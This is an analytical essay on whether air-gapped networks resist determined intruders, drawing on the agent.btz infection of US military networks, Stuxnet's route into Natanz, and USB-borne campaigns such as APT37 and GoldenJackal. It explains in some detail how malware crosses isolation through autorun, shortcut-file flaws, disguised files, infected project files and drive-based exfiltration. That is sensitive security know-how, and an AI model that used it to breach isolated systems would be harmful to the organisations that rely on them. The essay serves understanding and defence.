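# How reliable air gaps are against determined intruders

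## What an air gap is and what crossing one requires

An air gap is the physical separation of a computer or network from every outside network. No cable or radio link joins the two sides, so anyone moving a file across has to carry it, usually on a disc or a USB drive. Militaries, stock exchanges, insurers and biomedical manufacturers use air gaps for their most sensitive systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*. It quotes the head of the Indian Air Force, Air Chief Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, as telling a security conference that people cannot attack his networks by cyber means because they are air-gapped. He said the threat now comes from insiders, meaning people with authorised access who knowingly help an attacker or take data out.

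Dixit's claim holds for an attacker who can only work remotely. It is much less obvious for an intelligence service that can spend years on one target, recruit staff, tamper with equipment on its way to the site, or wait for an employee to carry something in.

### Physical separation and logical isolation

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a standard reference on internet terms, sets two conditions for an air gap. The two systems have no physical connection, and any logical connection between them is not automated, so data crosses "only manually, under human control". In Shirey's example, computers A and B are on opposite sides of a room, and a person moves data from A to B by carrying a disk across. The definition allows such transfers, so an air gap in this sense slows data transfer and limits it to manual means but does not stop it.

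The wording dates from a time when "physical" mostly meant a wire. In 2022 members of the CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for the companies issuing web certificates, discussed how to revise it. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022), a reply in that discussion, quotes one option that added the words "or wirelessly". In a US government glossary, NIST's entry for *logical perimeter* gives "air gap" as the common name for the place where a responsible person reviews what leaves a system, which would make the gap about as reliable as the reviewer.

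Commercial usage is looser still. TechTarget's *air gapping* lists three types, including a "logical air gap", in which encryption or access rules separate systems on the same network. "Logical isolation" is a better name for this, because software or settings, such as a firewall rule, separate equipment that remains physically connected. The distinction matters because an attacker can get past a setting remotely. Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu*, a Czech account of a Chinese espionage group called Velvet Ant, describes the victim's innermost segment as air-gapped, but it was only logically isolated. The intruders entered through a public web server, relayed their requests to an internal server, and logged in from there to a machine in the segment, which had no internet access. Every step required a working connection, so the intruders never had to cross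 an air gap.

People do carry data between isolated systems at the Middle Army headquarters of Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force (its army) in Itami, near Osaka. The headquarters has about 480 computers, according to 聯合新聞網's *隨身碟藏中國病毒 自衛隊系統遭侵入1年未察覺*, a Taiwanese summary of reporting by the Japanese business daily Nikkei. The army keeps an "open" system, which can connect to outside networks, isolated from a "closed" system for secret material, which cannot. Staff use USB drives every day to move data between the two. The article doesn't describe the wiring, so Itami may have an air gap in Shirey's sense or a strictly enforced logical isolation.

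### Why isolated systems still exchange data

An isolated computer cannot download software fixes from the internet, so an administrator has to download each one elsewhere and bring it in on removable media (USB drives, discs and other storage that people carry between computers). If this happens slowly, the isolated machines keep flaws long after they have been fixed elsewhere, and an intruder who gets inside can spread more easily than on the open internet. In a plant, engineers write the programs for industrial controllers on a workstation and then bring the files to the machinery. Data also has to come out, because the people who maintain or audit the machines want to read their logs somewhere else.

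Military planning has the same need. Drudge Retort's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* reproduces part of an interview with Henkel, who describes US Air Force pilots writing a CD, putting it into a classified system to finish planning the mission, and then carrying the same disc to the aircraft. He says USB drives later replaced the discs, and units in Afghanistan bought theirs from local shops. One man's recollection on an aggregator site is not enough to support his further claim that enemies began to supply those shops with infected drives. The routine itself is plausible enough, since an aircraft has to get its route and threat data from somewhere.

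New equipment is another way in, and rules about USB drives do not cover it. When a virus turned up on computers that supported drone operators at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, General Robert Kehler of US Strategic Command said it had probably entered while somebody changed a hard drive by hand, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Restrictions on thumb drives had by then been in force for a year. Kehler spoke before the forensic work had finished.

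Sites differ in which direction of data flow they guard. An organisation that keeps secrets tends to let data in with few checks and examine closely whatever leaves. A site concerned with the safety of machinery may let readings out freely but closely examines whatever comes in. Some sites replace hand-carried discs with a data diode, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. Because a diode is an automated, wired link, it does not meet Shirey's definition of an air gap.

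### The four tasks of an intruder

An intruder who wants to use a computer behind an air gap has up to four tasks. The intruder has to get code onto the computer and then get it to run, because a malicious file is harmless until a person or program opens it. The intruder may also want to direct the code once it is running, which specialists call command and control. If the aim is theft, the intruder also has to get the data out, which is called exfiltration. A single internet connection can serve for all of this, but across an air gap each step has to wait for something to carry the code, commands or data.

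A campaign by APT37, a hacking group linked to North Korea, illustrates the whole sequence. The security company Zscaler discovered it in December 2025, and Security.NL's *Malware besmet usb-sticks voor het infecteren van air-gapped systemen* describes the steps. The target opens a malicious file on an ordinary connected computer, which installs malware. The malware waits until somebody plugs in a USB drive, copies itself to it, hides the files already on it and leaves look-alikes with the same names. When the owner plugs the drive into an isolated computer and opens what seems to be a familiar document, the malware runs there, searches for files and copies them into a hidden folder on the drive. When the drive returns to the connected computer, the malware there reads the folder and sends the contents to the attackers. The attackers can also send commands to the isolated computer by the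 same route, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks*. The owner of the drive is an unwitting carrier, a person who brings malware across an air gap without knowing it. Security.NL's article describes what the tools do but names no isolated network that they reached.

Sabotage can be much simpler. The payload is the part of a malicious program that does the intended damage or theft, and an attacker who knows the target well enough can build it in advance, including the conditions under which it should act. Stuxnet, a worm built to attack one particular industrial control system, is the famous example. Such a program has to get in and run, but it needs no further orders and no way to send information back. The attacker has to prepare more instead, using knowledge of the target from sources such as earlier spying, a supplier or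 an insider, and can't correct a mistake once the program is inside.

Continuing espionage requires all four tasks, because spies rarely know in advance which files they will find and so need to look around, choose and ask for more. Cruder theft can work without direction. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared the known air-gap frameworks, which are sets of malware components that work together to pass data between an isolated computer and an attacker, and found that about half were one-way. These copied the data they were programmed to collect onto a drive, and the attackers could not update them or change what they collected. Most of the two-way frameworks were limited too, accepting only a handful of commands, such as stealing files that match a pattern or running a program already on the drive. Each command and each response had to wait until somebody carried the drive across.

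Researchers have sent data out of isolated computers in laboratories using sound, heat and stray radio waves. These covert channels (ways of sending data through something not meant for communication) generally work only if malware is already running on the isolated machine, so an intruder needs another way to install it.

Malware easily got into a closed Japanese military system at Itami on USB drives. In February 2025 a member of staff noticed that a computer was running slowly, and investigators then found the same malware on six of eight USB drives. People had plugged the infected drives into more than 50 computers over almost a year, and nearly half of those computers belonged to the closed system, as 聯合新聞網 reports. *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks* (Cluley, 2026) reports a defence ministry spokesperson's statement that the malware was an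 old type that only copied itself and sent nothing out. If so, the malware got in and ran, but nobody directed it or received anything from it. It may not even have been aimed at the army, since the drives were counterfeits of a kind sold at large online shops, and army analysts thought the virus had probably got onto them during assembly.

The ministry has an obvious interest in describing the infection as accidental. An American security firm had earlier linked the same malware to a Chinese hacking group, and outsiders cannot check the ministry's description because no public report names the malware. But even if the ministry is right, mass-produced malware reached a closed military system without a determined intruder behind it.

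### How a drive gets its code to run

A USB drive only stores data, and plugging one in doesn't necessarily run any program on it. Attackers have used three main methods to get a program on the drive to run.

The oldest method is autorun. Windows used to look for a small instruction file on a newly inserted disc or drive and start the program named there, a convenience meant for software installers. According to a reader's comment on the blog Schneier on Security (2011), which is a weak source, newer versions of Windows had stopped doing this by default, but the older Windows XP was still widespread, and it was in any case not hard to get a person to start the program by hand. Cluley was still advising organisations to switch autorun off in 2026. *Jumping the air gap*, a set of conference slides by ESET's Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz (2022), lists abuse of autorun and the related AutoPlay feature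 among the tricks that an unsuspecting user sets off, presumably because AutoPlay shows a menu and leaves the user to choose.

A flaw in how Windows displays shortcut files can let an attacker run code without anyone choosing to open a file. A shortcut is a small file that points to another file, and Windows has to find an icon for it before showing it in a folder. A flaw discovered in 2010 allowed a specially made shortcut to load an attacker's code during this step, so merely viewing the drive's contents was enough. Stuxnet used this flaw (CVE-2010-2568). Microsoft fixed it but had to keep fixing others like it. ESET counts more than ten critical flaws connected with shortcut files in the decade before its report. Connected computers receive each fix within days or weeks, but an isolated computer remains vulnerable until an administrator brings the fix to it. If the attacker has a zero-day,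 a flaw unknown to the software's maker, no fix exists yet.

The remaining way is a disguised file that the user opens. It may be a document containing malicious code, a doctored software installer, or a program disguised as something harmless. GoldenJackal, an espionage group that ESET found attacking government systems in Europe, seems to have used a fake folder. SC Media's *GoldenJackal threat group targets air-gapped government systems* reports that ESET's researchers think the malware probably hid the most recently changed folder on the drive, took its name and displayed a folder icon. A user who double-clicked to open the folder would start the program. APT37's look-alike shortcuts work on the same principle and need no flaw in how Windows displays them, though Security.NL points out that a user who switches the folder to its detailed view can see that they are shortcuts. No software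 update removes this method entirely, because it relies on users opening files on USB drives, which they normally do.

ESET has a separate category for code that someone with physical access runs deliberately. In these cases, the attacker has no trouble getting the code to run, and the hard part is recruiting or placing the person.

### Breaches that nobody finds or reports

The public knows only about air gap breaches that someone discovered and disclosed. Security companies find much new malware through telemetry, the reports their products send back from customers' computers. A computer behind an air gap sends no such reports, which ESET describes as a significant blind spot that delays discovery. Several of the malware frameworks ESET compared had been active for many years before anyone exposed them. Discovery is slow even where sensors work. Centrum.cz cites a 2026 report by the security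 firm Mandiant in which espionage intruders stayed in a network for a median of 122 days before anyone noticed them, and that figure excludes intruders who were never detected.

Detection also depends partly on luck. At Itami, the antivirus software didn't scan USB drives. The counterfeit drives contained cheap, slow memory cards, and a sluggish computer led to their discovery. A better-made drive might have gone unnoticed, so clumsy attempts are probably overrepresented among the known cases.

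The Japanese army did not disclose the infection, although it knew that similar drives were circulating widely. The public learned of it in June 2026 from leaked documents, which traced the drives to Ishikawa prefecture during relief work after the 2024 Noto earthquake. The prefecture told reporters that it could not confirm any record of buying them. Jiji Press' *Malware-Infected USB Brought in by GSDF Member* reports that the army gave a different account in September 2026, saying that a service member had brought the infected drive in and that it could not determine how the drive had been obtained. The drive's origin is therefore unresolved, even though the case is comparatively well documented.

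ESET's comparison counts a program as air-gap malware only if it has some offline channel for passing data to the attacker. It would therefore also exclude a program built only to enter, run and destroy.

Nobody has counted the air-gapped networks that were never breached, so a failure rate can't be calculated. Suppose that ten breaches are public, and that there are a thousand air-gapped networks, none breached more than once. If half of all breaches become public, twenty networks were breached, or 2 per cent. If only one in fifty does, five hundred were, or half. No published evidence makes it possible to choose between these estimates. The public record can also make air gaps look less reliable than they are, because an attack that an air gap stops usually leaves nothing to report, and an organisation whose isolation has held for twenty years has little reason to announce it.

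## Agent.btz on US military networks, from official accounts

In 2008 a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) called agent.btz spread through the US military's networks, including those that carry secret material. The blog Danger Room reported the infection that autumn, but the military kept the details classified for nearly two years. In August 2010 William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense and the Pentagon's second-highest official, described it in his Foreign Affairs essay *Defending a New Domain* as the most significant breach of US military computers ever (Lynn, 2010).

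Most of the official account comes from Lynn. The Associated Press (2010) and the Pentagon's news service, in *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010), reported his essay on the day the Pentagon released it. Both quote Lynn and add little of their own about the infection, so the essay and the two reports are effectively a single source.

### From a laptop to the classified networks

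According to Lynn, someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Code on the drive copied itself onto a network run by US Central Command, which was directing the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and then spread unnoticed through classified and unclassified systems. Lynn attributes the code to a foreign intelligence agency but doesn't say who plugged in the drive. The Associated Press reported that a spy agency carried out the breach by inserting the drive, which would mean the agency had someone on the base. Lynn's account is equally consistent with a soldier plugging in the drive without knowing what it contained.

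The essay also leaves out how the worm got from the unclassified side to the classified side, which Lynn explained a few weeks later in a talk in New York. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *Foreign Affairs LIVE*, he said that a thumb drive had carried data from the unclassified networks to the classified ones, and that until then "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". The Pentagon's version of the talk, *Remarks on Cyber at the Council on Foreign Relations* (Lynn, 2010), is headed "As Delivered" but omits this explanation and repeats the essay almost word for word. The transcript is probably right, because the Pentagon's news service reported the same explanation the next day. *2008 Cyberattack on United States DoD*, a timeline entry by the Center for Homeland Defense and Security, reproduces that report.

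If so, agent.btz reached the classified side along with data that somebody needed there and carried over. Every isolated network depends on this kind of transfer.

The fullest public account of the detection comes from Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016). In a passage quoted in Quartz's *A 2008 Russian hack on the US was way crazier than the one targeting the 2016 election*, engineers noticed on 24 October 2008 that a beacon, a signal by which malware tries to contact its operators, seemed to be coming from inside Central Command's classified computers. FirstFactCheck's *AgentBTZ* places the discovery at Fort Meade in Maryland, where a National Security Agency (NSA) team was monitoring military networks. This newsletter is a weak source, but it quotes Richard George, a former NSA official, who said he was in a meeting with President Bush and Vice President Cheney when someone passed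 him a note about malware on the secret network. He waited until the meeting ended to tell the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander.

Neither Lynn nor Kaplan dates the original infection, so outsiders can't work out how long the worm went unnoticed.

### The clean-up, the ban and Cyber Command

The military called its response Operation Buckshot Yankee. Removing the worm took nearly 14 months of stop-and-go work, according to *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010), which draws on interviews with officers who took part. The work was difficult partly because nobody had a list of the computers. General Kevin Chilton, who headed US Strategic Command, said he had asked how many there were and how they were configured, and couldn't get an answer in over a month. By Lynn's figures, the Defense Department had about seven million computing devices on 15,000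 networks.

A worm that spreads on removable drives is also hard to remove for good, because an infected drive left in a drawer can restart the infection after technicians have cleaned every computer in the building. This may help explain the stop-and-go pace, although Shachtman doesn't give a reason for it. In 2011 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Anup Ghosh, a former senior scientist at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, said the way agent.btz was configured made it likely to remain a threat.

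In November 2008 the Pentagon banned thumb drives and similar removable media throughout the department. It eased the ban in February 2010 to allow limited use. The ban made sense as an emergency measure because it did not require anyone to know which drives or computers were infected. But it also cut off a convenient way to move data between networks with no ordinary connection, which is presumably why the Pentagon did not keep it in full.

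Shachtman concludes that agent.btz sped up the creation of US Cyber Command, which brought the military's network defence and attack units under one commander. Senior officers had been considering a merger before November 2008, and *US Cyber Command's First Decade*, a history published by the Hoover Institution, also traces the idea to years before the command existed. Popular accounts often credit the worm with the command's founding, which is consistent with the dates. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the reorganisation in June 2009, and U.S. Strategic Command's *USCYBERCOM Announcement Message* (2010) gives 21 May 2010 as the day the command reached initial operating capability. According to U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History*, it combined separate task forces for defence and attack, which Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had created in 2004 by splitting a single task force.

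Lynn used the case to argue for "active defenses", which scan traffic where military networks meet the open internet. These scans would miss a worm carried in on a drive. He also wanted defenders to search for intruders already inside, which could have found agent.btz. The simpler steps of banning drives or switching off autorun would have worked earlier, by stopping this kind of worm from spreading. Lynn estimated in New York, very roughly, that routine updates, firewalls and monitoring would help against about 80 per cent of attacks. Agent.btz, which caused the Pentagon's worst breach, seems to have been one of those attacks.

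### How the worm spread and why it could not report back

Agent.btz was a variant of SillyFDC, an approximately three-year-old worm that the security firm Symantec had rated "Risk Level 1: Very Low" in 2007. When someone plugged a removable drive into an infected computer, the worm copied itself onto the drive, along with the instruction file that autorun looks for. If the next computer had autorun switched on, Windows ran the copy as soon as the drive went in. That computer then infected every drive plugged into it. The worm could spread this way without anyone opening a file or its makers doing anything further.

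According to FirstFactCheck, the worm also disguised itself by building a new file name from pieces of the names of neighbouring files. It left a file called thumb.dd on each drive, containing information about the infected computer and a log of the worm's activity.

On a computer with internet access, the worm could also search for data, open a backdoor (a hidden way into the computer) and send what it found to a remote server, depending on its configuration. Once it had made contact, the people running the server could, under some conditions, send back instructions and do whatever the computer's user could do. Of an intruder's four tasks, the worm used the drive for getting in and running, and needed the internet for command and control and exfiltration.

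That reliance was a serious handicap on a classified network. Shachtman writes that the military's secret network, SIPRNet, and its top-secret network, JWICS, had "only the thinnest of connections to the public internet". A copy of the worm on SIPRNet could try to contact its server but had no ordinary route to it. Shachtman quotes an earlier article from Threat Level, another blog at the same publisher, which argued that without an internet connection the intruders could not have used the backdoor or even known that the worm had reached Central Command's network.

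This is compatible with Kaplan's account of the beacon, because engineers monitoring the network from inside can see a program try to contact an outside server even if it gets no reply. The isolation may even have made the worm easier to notice. Computers on a classified network rarely have a good reason to try to reach an internet address, while on a connected network, contact with an unfamiliar web server is one event among millions.

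Kaplan writes that an "air gap" separated the classified networks from the internet. More exactly, they were separate networks with restricted transfer points, where equipment or staff controlled what could pass to and from other networks. Under Shirey's definition, they had an air gap only if people carried every item across by hand. If any of the connections were automatic, part of the separation was logical isolation. Agent.btz bypassed the transfer points because it travelled on a drive, so it is fair evidence that malware could enter a truly air-gapped network. It is less useful for judging whether data could get out, because these networks may have had exits that a fully separated network would not.

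The size of the networks also made them harder to protect. Guarding one air-gapped computer in a locked room means watching a single set of ports, but the Pentagon's classified networks served bases in many countries, and every USB port on every machine was a possible entrance. The worm needed only one of them to reach computers that people thought were safely isolated.

### Whether a spy agency aimed it at the Pentagon

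Shachtman reports that members of the military who fought the worm in Operation Buckshot Yankee were reluctant to call it the work of a hostile government, although Lynn had attributed it to a foreign intelligence agency. One officer said that some colleagues had wanted to retaliate, but that months later the forensic work was still going on and who was responsible "was never clear". Russian hackers had used the code before, he added, "But who knows?" SecurityWeek reported that computer-security commentators outside the military also found Lynn's account of the incident hard to believe.

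Much of the doubt that an intelligence service was behind Agent.btz came from the quality of the tool. A service targeting secret American networks would have good reason to write new malware, but Agent.btz was a variant of a common worm and had no good way to send data back from the most important networks. It also spread indiscriminately. An ordinary infection could have looked much the same, as the counterfeit drives at Itami did.

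Lynn responded by telephone on the day the essay came out. He said the worm "was tied to a foreign intelligence service" and refused to discuss the forensic evidence. His essay had made a stronger claim, that the agency itself placed the code on the drive. A worm can be tied to a spy service because the service wrote that variant or ran the server it contacted, even if nobody there aimed it at Central Command. When asked why spies would launch such a poor attack, Lynn agreed that it was not the most capable threat, but said this supported his point because even a weak tool had compromised the Pentagon. That is a good argument for better defences, but it does not explain why an intelligence agency would have chosen the tool.

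An attacker might reuse old, widely used code because it takes little effort and reveals little about who they are. An attacker who expected autorun to be switched on and soldiers to share drives would not need anything better, and the worm did reach the classified networks.

Neither side's position is easy to check. Lynn could see intelligence, such as intercepted communications, that the officers cleaning computers may never have seen. But he was also promoting a new strategy and a new command, and he told Shachtman that he had discussed the incident to highlight the Pentagon's policy response. The officers had worked on the infection directly, but they spoke anonymously, and their uncertainty about who was responsible is not evidence that no government was. Lynn warned in his essay that identifying an attacker can take months, if it is possible at all.

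The 2011 report in Dawn cites unnamed people who called Russia the top suspect in the agent.btz infection but did not explain why. In December 2016, a joint report on Russian hacking by the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security listed agent.btz among many names linked to Russia's civilian and military intelligence services, without giving evidence for that entry. Together, these statements make it likely that the worm was connected to Russian intelligence, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone planned for it to reach SIPRNet.

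### Where the drive came from

Lynn never said where the drive came from, and at least three stories about its origin have circulated. In the most familiar one, somebody left infected drives in a car park at the base and a curious soldier picked one up. That story is usually told without a named witness.

The second account, in FirstFactCheck, suggests that a soldier in Kabul used a drive on an internet café computer and then on the base. FirstFactCheck also reports George's view that the infection probably started in such a café. George was in a position to hear what the investigators thought, but he was recalling the events years later.

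According to Quartz's summary of Kaplan's book, Russian agents noticed that American service members bought computer supplies at kiosks near NATO's headquarters in Kabul. The agents supplied the kiosks with drives that already contained the malware and waited for someone to buy one and use it in a secure computer. In 2026 Henkel, a former serviceman, similarly recalled infected drives in Afghan shops. Drudge Retort took his account from an interview published elsewhere, so it is not a second source for what he said. Kaplan's version had been in print for about ten years by 2026. Henkel may have been confirming it from his own experience or repeating a story he had heard since.

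Two of the three stories take place in Kabul, whereas Lynn put the laptop at a base in the Middle East. Afghanistan isn't usually counted as part of the Middle East, but Central Command was responsible for both, and Lynn may have been using the term loosely. There may also have been no single first drive. The worm infected every drive connected to an infected computer and was already spreading outside the military, so it could have arrived several times at different bases.

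The stories imply different amounts of effort and call for different defences. Stocking the right kiosks takes local agents and knowledge of where soldiers shop, while scattering drives in a car park takes one visit. A café infection may take no planning, since malware on public computers spreads to drives plugged into them. A rule against using found drives would stop the car-park method, and buying drives only from approved suppliers would stop the kiosk method. Neither would prevent a café infection, because a properly bought drive can pick up the worm in ordinary use. The Pentagon's general ban on the drives covered all three methods.

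In each account, someone brings in the worm unknowingly, so the attacker never has to recruit anyone or get near a classified computer.

### Whether classified data got out

Agent.btz's entry into US military networks and its spread there are well established. Lynn, a senior official, reported both publicly and had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing failure. The officers who disputed his account of who was responsible did not dispute that the worm had reached classified systems. The Pentagon's response also supports his account. It banned the USB drives its staff used constantly and spent more than a year cleaning its computers.

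These accounts do not establish whether the worm stole classified data. Lynn's essay says that data "could be transferred to servers under foreign control" and describes the program as "poised" to deliver plans to an adversary. Both phrases describe what the worm was able to do. The essay also says that adversaries have taken thousands of files from the networks of the United States, its allies and its contractors, including weapons blueprints and operational plans. That passage covers ten years and explicitly includes intrusions other than the one in 2008. The Associated Press noted that Lynn did not disclose what secrets, if any, the intruders had stolen. An officer who took part in the operation told Shachtman that how much information the worm had grabbed, whether it got out and who received it "was all unclear".

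Classified data could have left the networks by two routes, though none of these accounts shows that it left by either. One of the limited connections between the classified networks and the internet might have let the worm's traffic through. Or someone might have used a drive on SIPRNet and later plugged it into an infected computer with internet access, which could then have sent out information from the drive. The log that the worm left on each drive makes this second route conceivable, and the route resembles the offline channels that ESET looked for in its comparison of 17 frameworks. But the log described the infected computers and the worm's activity on them, which would have been useful to a spy planning the next step but much less revealing than the war plans themselves.

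## Stuxnet's route into Natanz, from forensic analysis

Stuxnet is a worm designed to damage centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's plant in Natanz. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported it in June 2010, when it had been spreading for at least a year. The public account of agent.btz depends mostly on what one official chose to disclose, but researchers outside government had thousands of copies of Stuxnet to take apart, and each copy contained a record of the computers it had passed through.

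Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers run the machinery at Natanz, opening valves and setting motor speeds. Engineers program these controllers from Windows computers using Siemens's Step 7 software, and Stuxnet reached the controllers through those Windows computers.

The attackers first infected Iranian companies that design and install industrial automation. Somebody then had to carry the worm, on a laptop or USB drive or in a project file, to a computer that engineers used to program the plant's controllers. From there, it altered the controllers, which changed how the centrifuges ran. Researchers can trace the first infections from the worm's records and its effect on the controllers from its code, but they have had to infer how it got into the plant.

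### The record inside each copy

Whenever Stuxnet infected a computer, it recorded the time, the computer's name and its network domain in a log inside itself. From 2010 it also recorded the computer's IP addresses. Each new copy carried the whole log, so a copy found far outside Iran could still contain the name of the first computer in its chain of infections.

In *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), researchers at the security firm Symantec, used these logs to trace about 12,000 infections, in 1,800 network domains, back to ten first infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. They had collected 3,280 distinct copies of Stuxnet by February 2011. The ten first infections came in three waves: four in June and July 2009, one in March 2010 and five in April and May 2010.

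Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) named the organisations, which Symantec had not done. The Russian security company had collected copies of the worm for two years and analysed more than 2,000 of them. Its researchers identified the companies mainly from domain names in the logs, and they were more certain about some than others.

| Label used by Symantec | Company and business | First infections | Kaspersky's confidence |
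|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | Foolad Technic, Isfahan: automation for steel and power plants | 23 June 2009, 26 April 2010 | High |
| Domain B | Behpajooh, Isfahan: industrial automation | 28 June 2009, 23 March and 13 May 2010 | High, since the domain has the company's name |
| Domain C | Neda Industrial Group: industrial automation | 7 July 2009 | No doubt |
| Domain D | Control-Gostar Jahed, Tehran: industrial automation | July 2009 | Nearly certain |
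| Domain E | Kalaye Electric: centrifuge development | 11 May 2010, on three computers | Most probable of two candidates |

The exact day Control-Gostar Jahed was infected is uncertain. Kaspersky gives 7 July, while some copies of Symantec's dossier give 7 July and others 19 July. Symantec lists 26 days and 16 hours between when that version of Stuxnet was built and the infection, which fits only 19 July.

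Kalaye Electric would be the most revealing victim, because it was the main site where Iran developed and tested the IR-1, the centrifuge model used at Natanz. Its identification is also the least certain, since the name in the logs is "Kala", which could equally stand for Kala Naft, another sanctioned company that Kaspersky connects with the nuclear programme.

The logs probably omit some of the first victims. Symantec monitored traffic to the worm's servers and counted about 100,000 infected computers by the end of September 2010. The 12,000 traced infections are therefore a minority even among computers with internet access. Very few of the recovered copies were the 2009 version, and neither Symantec nor Kaspersky reports a chain of infections that ends at a computer in Natanz.

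How far an infection spread depended heavily on the connections between organisations. Three infections began at Behpajooh, but only the one in March 2010 spread widely. On 24 April it reached a network that Kaspersky thinks belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, which deals with dozens of other enterprises. Within two or three months it had spread to thousands of computers, and by July it had reached companies in Russia and Belarus. Kaspersky's logs contain no sign that the infections at Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed spread beyond those companies.

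### What the timing says about USB drives

The developers compiled the 2009 version at 16:31 on 22 June 2009. A computer at Foolad Technic recorded its infection at 4:40 the next morning, about twelve hours later. Kaspersky argues that this almost completely rules out infection by USB drive, because nobody could have taken one from the developers to Isfahan so quickly.

The argument depends on two clocks, one on the developers' computer and one on the victim's. Symantec warns that time zones or wrong settings could distort any of these intervals. Time zones could change the gap by several hours, which would still leave very little time for a journey, but a badly set clock could change it by any amount. Symantec nevertheless considers the compilation dates accurate because they agree with the infection times and the version numbers in the code.

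The twelve hours make it less likely that a drive travelled from the developers, but a helper in Isfahan could have received the file over the internet and copied it onto a drive there. An email attachment, or access the attackers already had to the company's network, would also have been fast enough.

The other nine first infections happened between six and 28 days after compilation, which is ample time for someone to carry a drive to the target. At the company that was probably Kalaye Electric, three computers were infected on the same day. Kaspersky takes this as a sign that the worm did not arrive by email, since opening an attachment would normally infect only one computer. Symantec infers that somebody plugged the same drive into all three. That fits the worm's code, which made it delete itself from a drive after infecting three computers. However, two of the recorded times are only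 17 seconds apart, which leaves little time to move a single drive between computers, unless their clocks disagreed.

This timing does not apply to the last step into the plant. Foolad Technic was an ordinary company, and its computers could have picked up the worm over a network connection. In a reconstruction that Symantec labels as speculation, the worm spread through an organisation over the local network, then crossed on a removable drive to an engineering computer that never connected to an untrusted network.

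### How the worm spread

The oldest known version, which Symantec numbers 0.5, spread in only one way. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that someone submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, and that the attackers had registered its control servers two years earlier. No antivirus company recognised it at the time. Later versions spread in more and more ways.

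| Means of spread | Version 0.5 | June 2009 version | March and April 2010 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens project files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| USB drives | Only inside project files on the drive | Autorun | Shortcut-file flaw |
| Local network | No | Yes | Yes |
| Updates passed between infected computers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A Step 7 project file contains the programs and settings for a set of controllers. Stuxnet added its own files to the project folder and changed one existing file, so the Siemens software loaded the worm when an engineer opened the project. This was a very good way to cross an air gap, because engineers have to bring project files to the machinery. An engineer might also email an infected project to a colleague. The method worked only on computers with the Siemens software, so version 0.5 could not spread through computers without it.

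The 2009 and 2010 versions could infect any suitable Windows computer from a USB drive. The 2009 version used an autorun trick and added a second "Open" command to the drive's menu. Choosing that command started the worm and then opened the drive as usual. In 2010 the developers replaced this method with the flaw in shortcut files. Once running, the worm hid its files on the drive.

Within a local network, these versions copied themselves to shared folders and exploited two Windows flaws, one in the service that manages printers and one in a file-sharing service. Microsoft had fixed the file-sharing flaw in 2008 but did not fix the printer flaw until September 2010. The worm also logged in to database servers of WinCC, the Siemens software that displays plant data, using a password Siemens had built into the product.

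Infected computers on the same network compared their versions of Stuxnet, and whichever had the older version received the newer one. An infected project file could also deliver a newer version. This let the developers update copies on computers without internet access, provided one updated copy reached the same network, for instance on a drive.

### The limits on spread and why they failed

The developers tried to limit the worm's spread. Each drive could infect only three computers, and an infected computer stopped infecting drives after 21 days. Version 0.5 stopped infecting computers on 4 July 2009, and the later versions had an end date of 24 June 2012. Unlike many ordinary worms, no version tried to spread to random internet addresses.

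These limits slowed the worm but did not contain it. Every newly infected computer could infect more drives for another three weeks, and each of those drives could infect three more computers. Symantec recorded infections in more than 155 countries, although about 60 per cent of the infected computers were in Iran.

In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the German control-system specialist Ralph Langner argues that contractors spread Stuxnet beyond Natanz by taking infected laptops to their other customers. In his account, other contractors then visited those customers' networks, and some of these companies had remote connections to partners abroad. Symantec likewise attributes the spread beyond the first victims to those victims' work with partner organisations. Langner rejects the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet escape when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller.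 An infected controller holds only the payload and none of the code for spreading, so it cannot infect a laptop.

### A payload that needed no orders

On a computer connected to the internet, the 2009 and 2010 versions contacted one of two servers with names that suggested football websites. They sent the computer's name, its domain and whether it had the Siemens software. The server could reply with a program for the worm to run. Symantec had not seen either server send such a program when it wrote its report, but the attackers could have used this channel to add tools or updates.

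The attackers could not count on this channel at the target. Symantec reasons that the target engineering computer was unlikely to have internet access, and that the developers therefore put everything needed for the sabotage into the worm. McDonald and colleagues give the same explanation for the design of version 0.5.

Both groups infer from the worm's design and common industry practice that the target was isolated. Neither had a plan of the Natanz network, so they could not tell whether it had a strict air gap or relied partly on logical isolation.

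Falliere and colleagues estimate that preparing such a worm may have taken five to ten core developers six months, along with many other people for testing and management and a copy of the control equipment to test on. Langner thinks the tests also required working centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because empty ones would respond differently.

A self-contained payload could also become outdated. Version 0.5 depended so closely on the arrangement of the centrifuges that, according to Langner, quite small changes at the plant would have made it useless, and Iran later changed the arrangement.

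The attackers could not remotely remove Stuxnet's code from a controller once the worm had altered it, because Stuxnet had no function for doing so. When Iran blocked traffic to the servers in August 2010, the attackers could no longer monitor or update the infected computers, but copies already on controllers could keep running.

### How it recognised the plant

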